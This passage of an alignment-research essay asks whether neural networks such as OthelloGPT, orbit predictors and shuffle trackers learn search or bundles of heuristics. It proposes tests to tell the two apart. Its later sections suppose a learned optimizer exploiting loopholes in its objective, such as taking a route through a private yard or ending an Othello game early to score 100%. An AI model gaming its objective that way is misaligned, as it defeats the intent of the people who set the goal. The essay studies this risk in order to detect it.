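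Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that makes up to four successive checks of the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the fifth layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched a pattern that makes a move legal. On squares away from the centre, this pushed the move's probability below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where the rule applied, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern made the move legal. The rules clearly affect the network's predictions, but most moves were not suppressed this far, so the network must have other ways of finding them.

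A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a collection of local checks if all its steps ran at once. Other commenters pointed out that replaying a game move by move can take 60 steps, while the network has eight layers and can't feed a finished board back into itself. Local rules may therefore be close to the best method available to it. One test of whether these rules amount to an algorithm is whether a short program could generate all of them, for example by applying one pattern to every square in every direction.

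### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

An accurate record of the current situation may still be of little use for new questions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

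$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them.

The network predicted forces badly after it was fine-tuned to output the force on a planet. It was then fine-tuned on 10,000 solar systems, and a program searched for the formula that best described its predicted forces in each of five samples. The program found a different formula each time, including cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law in every sample.

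They ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small set of labelled games, and checked its labels on other games. Two games that reach the same board by different moves should get the same label, so the researchers measured how often they did:

$$\Pr\left(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid x \text{ and } x' \text{ reach the same board}\right)$$

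A transformer that had learned to predict moves before being fine-tuned to label games scored 0.703, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.708, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

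The fine-tuning result and the probes that read the board from Othello-GPT can both hold, because they test different things. The probes and edits show that a network uses the board to predict the next move, while the fine-tuning test shows whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new. A network could contain the board but might still learn the new labels in an easier way that doesn't use it.

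The orbit result weakens the case that an accurate predictor can forecast the effects of its own outputs. The network predicted the planets' orbits almost perfectly but could not supply the forces that someone would need to know to steer a spacecraft. Language models may do better because they learn from far more varied data, including physics textbooks.

### Shortcuts in tracking shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 shuffles. They found no evidence that the models followed the shuffles one at a time. They found models that combine a shortcut with a more general procedure.

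Some networks merged neighbouring shuffles, much as the graph-searching networks merged sets of reachable points. After one layer, a position holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles. Each further layer doubles that number, so *l* layers cover the last 2*ˡ* shuffles, and seven layers are enough for 100.

Other networks first computed parity, which is whether an arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach. A network can do this in a few layers by counting the odd shuffles. Parity rules out three of the six possible orders of three objects, and these networks then used merging to choose among the rest.

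Which method a network used depended on its design, its starting weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers could also influence the choice through earlier training, since networks first trained on parity alone went on to use the parity shortcut.

Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. In the networks that combined a parity shortcut with merging shuffles, the parity of the answer stayed correct for longer sequences than the full order did. The networks that only merged shuffles generally did better on longer sequences.

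### Search built out of heuristics

Some alignment researchers argue that internal search would look like such mixtures. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on instincts shaped by years of slower searching rather than running a full search. These instincts may include looking a move or two ahead, ignoring most of the options, or remembering how a familiar position plays out. Because a transformer needs a separate copy of every search step, a mixture of shortcuts would use its weights more efficiently. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay that describes neural networks as collections of simple learned functions, also says that this description doesn't rule out some form of search.

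On this view, networks gradually do more searching, with no clear point at which they become learned optimizers. The proponents made predictions that could prove them wrong, including that networks trained on the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit, will not learn the textbook methods. A critic expected a network with more layers than the weight limit to learn one of these methods, which builds up the answer from smaller limits. One proponent said that finding this would change their mind considerably.

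The evidence so far mostly supports the mixture view. The shuffling networks combine a shortcut with merging, and the chess network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead also has a learned preference for safe moves that can override the look-ahead. The proponents also predicted that a language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. That prediction looks less certain. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and plain sums, which shows that models can share machinery between tasks, at least for something as simple as addition.

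Finding heuristics therefore doesn't exclude search, but a mixture of the two may not be dangerous in the way a learned optimizer would be. To find a loophole, a network has to evaluate an option that its training data didn't contain and score it highly. Suppose a route-giver searches two junctions ahead and also has many rules about staying on marked roads. Its search might find a shortcut through a private yard, but the rules would lower that route's score. Without a distinct objective to overrule them, the rules could keep it from choosing the shortcut.

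This objection is stronger against far-fetched loopholes than against ordinary ones. A network can push consistently in one direction without storing a single objective. If a hundred rules each slightly favour shorter routes, together they amount to a preference for short routes, which could be enough to choose the yard. The brakes also depend on the rules covering the case, and rules learned from ordinary data are least reliable in unusual situations.

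### Telling the two apart

Researchers can test whether a network uses a collection of rules or a search by running it outside its training conditions. The table shows what each would tend to do. A mixture should fall somewhere in between.

| Test | Collection of rules | Search with its own objective |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | Gives poor or conflicting answers where its patterns don't apply | Works as long as its model of the situation holds |
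| Greater depth than in training | Fails soon after the training range | Works until it runs out of layers or repeated steps |
| Changed goal | Has to relearn many rules | Adapts once the score changes |

No finite set of new test cases can settle whether a model searches or follows heuristics. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, explain this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that matches addition below 57 and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Passing more tests only moves the point at which the two could differ. Experimenters can still choose cases where the most likely heuristics and a real search would give different answers, as Jenner and colleagues did with their altered chess positions.

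Barman and colleagues found that models were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small multiplication model learned to represent the carried digit when its training examples had spaces between the digits. The form of the data can therefore decide whether a network learns a general step.

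Large models make more revealing errors. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models from 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in a model that could run code. Misaligned numbers and wrong carries explained 87.9% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying errors looked largely like independent slips. If a model slips on each difficult carry with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* such carries right with probability

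$$(1-p)^n$$

If each carry independently has a 2% chance of a slip, the chance of getting every carry right is 82% for 10 carries and 55% for 30. This gradual decline suggests an unreliable procedure more than a set of rules that stops applying at a certain length.

A network that fails at greater depth may still be searching, since the graph-searching networks also failed slightly beyond the depths they were trained on. Experimenters should therefore test whether extra computation helps. If a network solves deeper problems when it can write out steps or run its layers again, its limit is probably the number of steps it can take. If extra computation makes no difference, the network is more likely to be relying on rules.

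Testing a network with a changed goal bears most directly on loopholes, because it separates the network's knowledge of a situation from the objective it applies. The experiments by Vafa and colleagues come closest to this test. They kept the same solar systems and games but asked for a new output, and their networks mostly did badly. However, the new outputs were facts about the situation, not goals to achieve.

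Researchers could test this more directly by training a network on Othello games between strong players, then fine-tuning it on a few games in which the player with fewer pieces wins. A network that searches and scores final positions would need to reverse one comparison, while a network with separate rules for corners, edges and the centre would have to relearn most of them.

The researchers could then choose a goal with a loophole. For example, they might want a player to take over the board, and score the player by its share of the pieces at the end. A player that captured all its opponent's pieces early would then score 100% on a nearly empty board. A network that searches for a high score should learn to aim for such endings even if the new games contained none, whereas a network that relies on rules learned from ordinary games probably would not.
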